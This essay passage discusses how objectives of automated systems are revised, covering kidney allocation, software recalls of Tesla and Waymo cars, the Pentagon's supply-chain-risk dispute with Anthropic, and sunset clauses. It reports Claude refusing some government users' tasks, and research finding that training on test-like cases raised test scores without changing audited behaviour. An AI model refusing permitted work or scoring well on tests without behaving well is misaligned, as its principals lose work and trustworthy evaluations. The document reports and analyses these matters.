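Moving some people up a list should move others down. If the number of kidneys had stayed fixed, a gain of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings for Black candidates would have meant roughly 2.4 fewer for everyone else. But the study found an increase of 0.6 for other candidates, which was not statistically significant. An increase in the supply of kidneys could have hidden the loss, and a study of this kind can't fully separate the policy's effects from those of other changes at the time.

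Caputo's *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) notes that people can sometimes correct a flawed algorithm in ways they couldn't correct a human decision-maker. The kidney equation supports this, since a hospital can recalculate an old result exactly but can't rerun a doctor's judgment from 2015. But laboratories had used race adjustments of this kind since 1999, so the flaw lasted more than two decades. The correction also came too late for patients who had died or become too sick for a transplant.

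### Changing driving behavior by recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, can change how a car drives without writing a new rule. If a vehicle has a safety defect, the manufacturer must recall and repair it, and NHTSA can order a recall if the manufacturer refuses. If the defect is in software, the manufacturer can repair it by sending an update over the internet.

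In 2020, Tesla gave some drivers a test version of its driver-assistance software that let their cars roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla intended this behavior. Many human drivers do the same thing, and stopping fully takes longer. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla agreed to recall nearly 54,000 vehicles and turned the feature off. It said it knew of no crashes caused by the feature.

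In effect, the agency replaced a trade-off between caution and convenience with a side constraint. It didn't hold a vote or take comments on rolling stops, but the constraint came from state legislatures, which had already required drivers to stop. A recall has a weaker democratic basis when it changes behavior that no law covers, such as how long a car waits before passing a cyclist.

A recall also doesn't guarantee that the behavior will change. In 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's driverless cars had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times since the start of the school year. At least five of these incidents happened after Waymo updated its software to fix the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools when children were arriving or leaving. Waymo filed a recall covering about 3,000 vehicles in December, and the National Transportation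 Safety Board opened its own inquiry in January 2026.

Tesla could delete a feature its engineers had written. Waymo's cars were already supposed to stop for school buses, so the company had to make the software follow an existing rule in more situations, which is harder to do and to verify. After a recall, regulators could require a company to report how often the behavior occurs, in addition to confirming that it has installed the update.

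### The Pentagon and Anthropic

When a government buys an AI system, the vendor often keeps the power to change it. The Pentagon has treated that power as a security risk.

Anthropic's contracts prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. In February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. In March, he formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

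The department relied on a 2018 law that lets agencies exclude suppliers to protect national security. The law defines supply chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or spy on its operation. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

On September 25, 2026, a D.C. Circuit appeals panel ruled 2–1 for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority noted that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation already under way, so the department couldn't be sure that Claude would work as needed. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box"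 at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The government's supporters also appeal to accountability. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank that supports the Trump administration, says that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. On this view, Congress and the president should decide what the military may do, and a company that disagrees can decline the contract.

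On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition, in which Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the legally required notice and chance to respond, though the majority had found that the department notified the company promptly and gave it a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion afterward. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* describes the company's argument that an urgent threat is hard to reconcile with the department wanting Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while banning other contractors from using it.

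A federal court in California had sided with Anthropic in August on a parallel designation under a different law. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record "slim". Techdirt's *supply chain risk* reports that the court found unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech, canceled the designation and permanently barred the government from enforcing it. The appeals court instead held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting regulation of AI.

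The petition for rehearing was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

The government's worry about control is reasonable, since military planners need to know whether a system will work tomorrow as it did today. But almost every AI vendor trains its models to refuse some requests and can update them. If that is enough to make a company a supply chain risk, officials could exclude nearly any AI company they disagreed with. A contract could partly address the worry by locking the model version and requiring notice before any update, but it wouldn't remove restrictions the model learned in training.

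Neither outcome would settle who should decide whether AI may select and attack targets without human approval. A term allowing any lawful use leaves that decision to existing law, which Congress can change. A vendor's prohibition can fill a gap while Congress does nothing, but voters can't remove the vendor's executives, and the prohibition doesn't bind its competitors.

### When new text doesn't change behavior

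If Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's term, Claude might still have refused some lawful requests, because changing a contract doesn't retrain a model. Retraining may not stop such refusals either.

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al.) reported experiments with older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's scores on that test but not its behavior in separate audits.

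In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

Suppose a legislature amends the law so that chatbots must not discourage children from seeing their friends. A developer could add this rule to its specification, train the model on a thousand conversations about friends and pass a test made of similar conversations. The model might still discourage a child from joining a soccer team. A regulator would learn more by testing the model in situations the developer hadn't trained it on, including long conversations where the subject comes up indirectly. The results from *Teaching Claude Why* also suggest that legislators should publish their reasons along with the rule, since training a model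 on why a rule exists may work better. But those experiments concerned one company's models and did not test statutes.

### Easy revision and stability

Revising an objective too rarely leaves an outdated one in place, but each revision requires staff to test the system and consult the public, and it may harm people who planned around the old rules. For example, a kidney patient who has waited nine years could lose much of their priority if the transplant network suddenly cut the weight on waiting time.

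A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose each revision costs *K*, and the yearly harm from an outdated objective starts at zero and grows by *c* each year until the next revision. If the agency revises every *T* years, its average yearly cost is:

K ÷ T + cT ÷ 2

The average yearly total of revision costs and harm is lowest when an agency revises the objective every T = √(2K ÷ c) years, where K is the cost of a revision and c is how much the yearly harm grows each year between revisions. If a revision costs $8 million and the yearly harm grows by $1 million each year, the agency should revise every four years. If better tools cut the cost of a revision to $2 million, it should revise every two years. Cheaper revisions therefore justify revising more often, but less than proportionally. This calculation depends on each revision being an improvement. If whoever wins an election can rewrite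 the objective's weights to favor their supporters, making revision cheaper can leave people worse off.

Legislators can force a review with a sunset clause, under which a rule expires on a set date unless they renew it. This shifts the burden of argument to those who want to keep the rule. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and most states soon followed. Many later repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of time and closed few important agencies.

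A benefits office still has to decide claims the day after its software's objective expires, so the law must specify whether the office switches to human decisions, returns to an earlier version of the objective or uses a simple rule such as first come, first served. If the fallback is bad enough, legislators will renew almost any objective to avoid it.

Sunset clauses are better suited to an objective's weights than to its side constraints. A weight reflects a balance that may change as costs and needs change, so a regular vote on it is useful. If a side constraint such as a limit on wrongful denials expires because legislators are busy, people lose its protection even though no one voted to remove it. Those people are often a minority who couldn't win a new vote.

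For the same reason, constraints should usually be harder to change than weights. A legislature could put the limit on wrongful denials in a statute, let the agency adjust the weights within a fixed range after public comment, and let the vendor retrain the model under a published plan. In the United States, the statute would bind the agency and the vendor, but a later Congress could repeal it by an ordinary majority. Making a constraint hard to change is risky if the constraint is wrong. A rule against using any information about race, for example, could have stopped the organ network from identifying the patients it owed waiting time.

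The law would have to protect how wrongful denials are measured as well as the limit on them. If the agency could redefine a "wrongful" denial as one that a claimant successfully appealed, it could meet the limit by making appeals harder. In the kidney case, the threshold of 20 stayed the same for years while the equation behind it treated patients differently.

In an emergency, officials may need to act before they can consult anyone. The law could let an agency switch a system off or tighten a constraint immediately, but require the full procedure before it loosens one. Emergency changes could also expire automatically. The organ network's rules have worked roughly this way, with public comments due within six months of an emergency change and expiry within a year. That would let patients who objected to the new lung score comment before it became permanent, though the network could already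 have used it to allocate hundreds of lungs.
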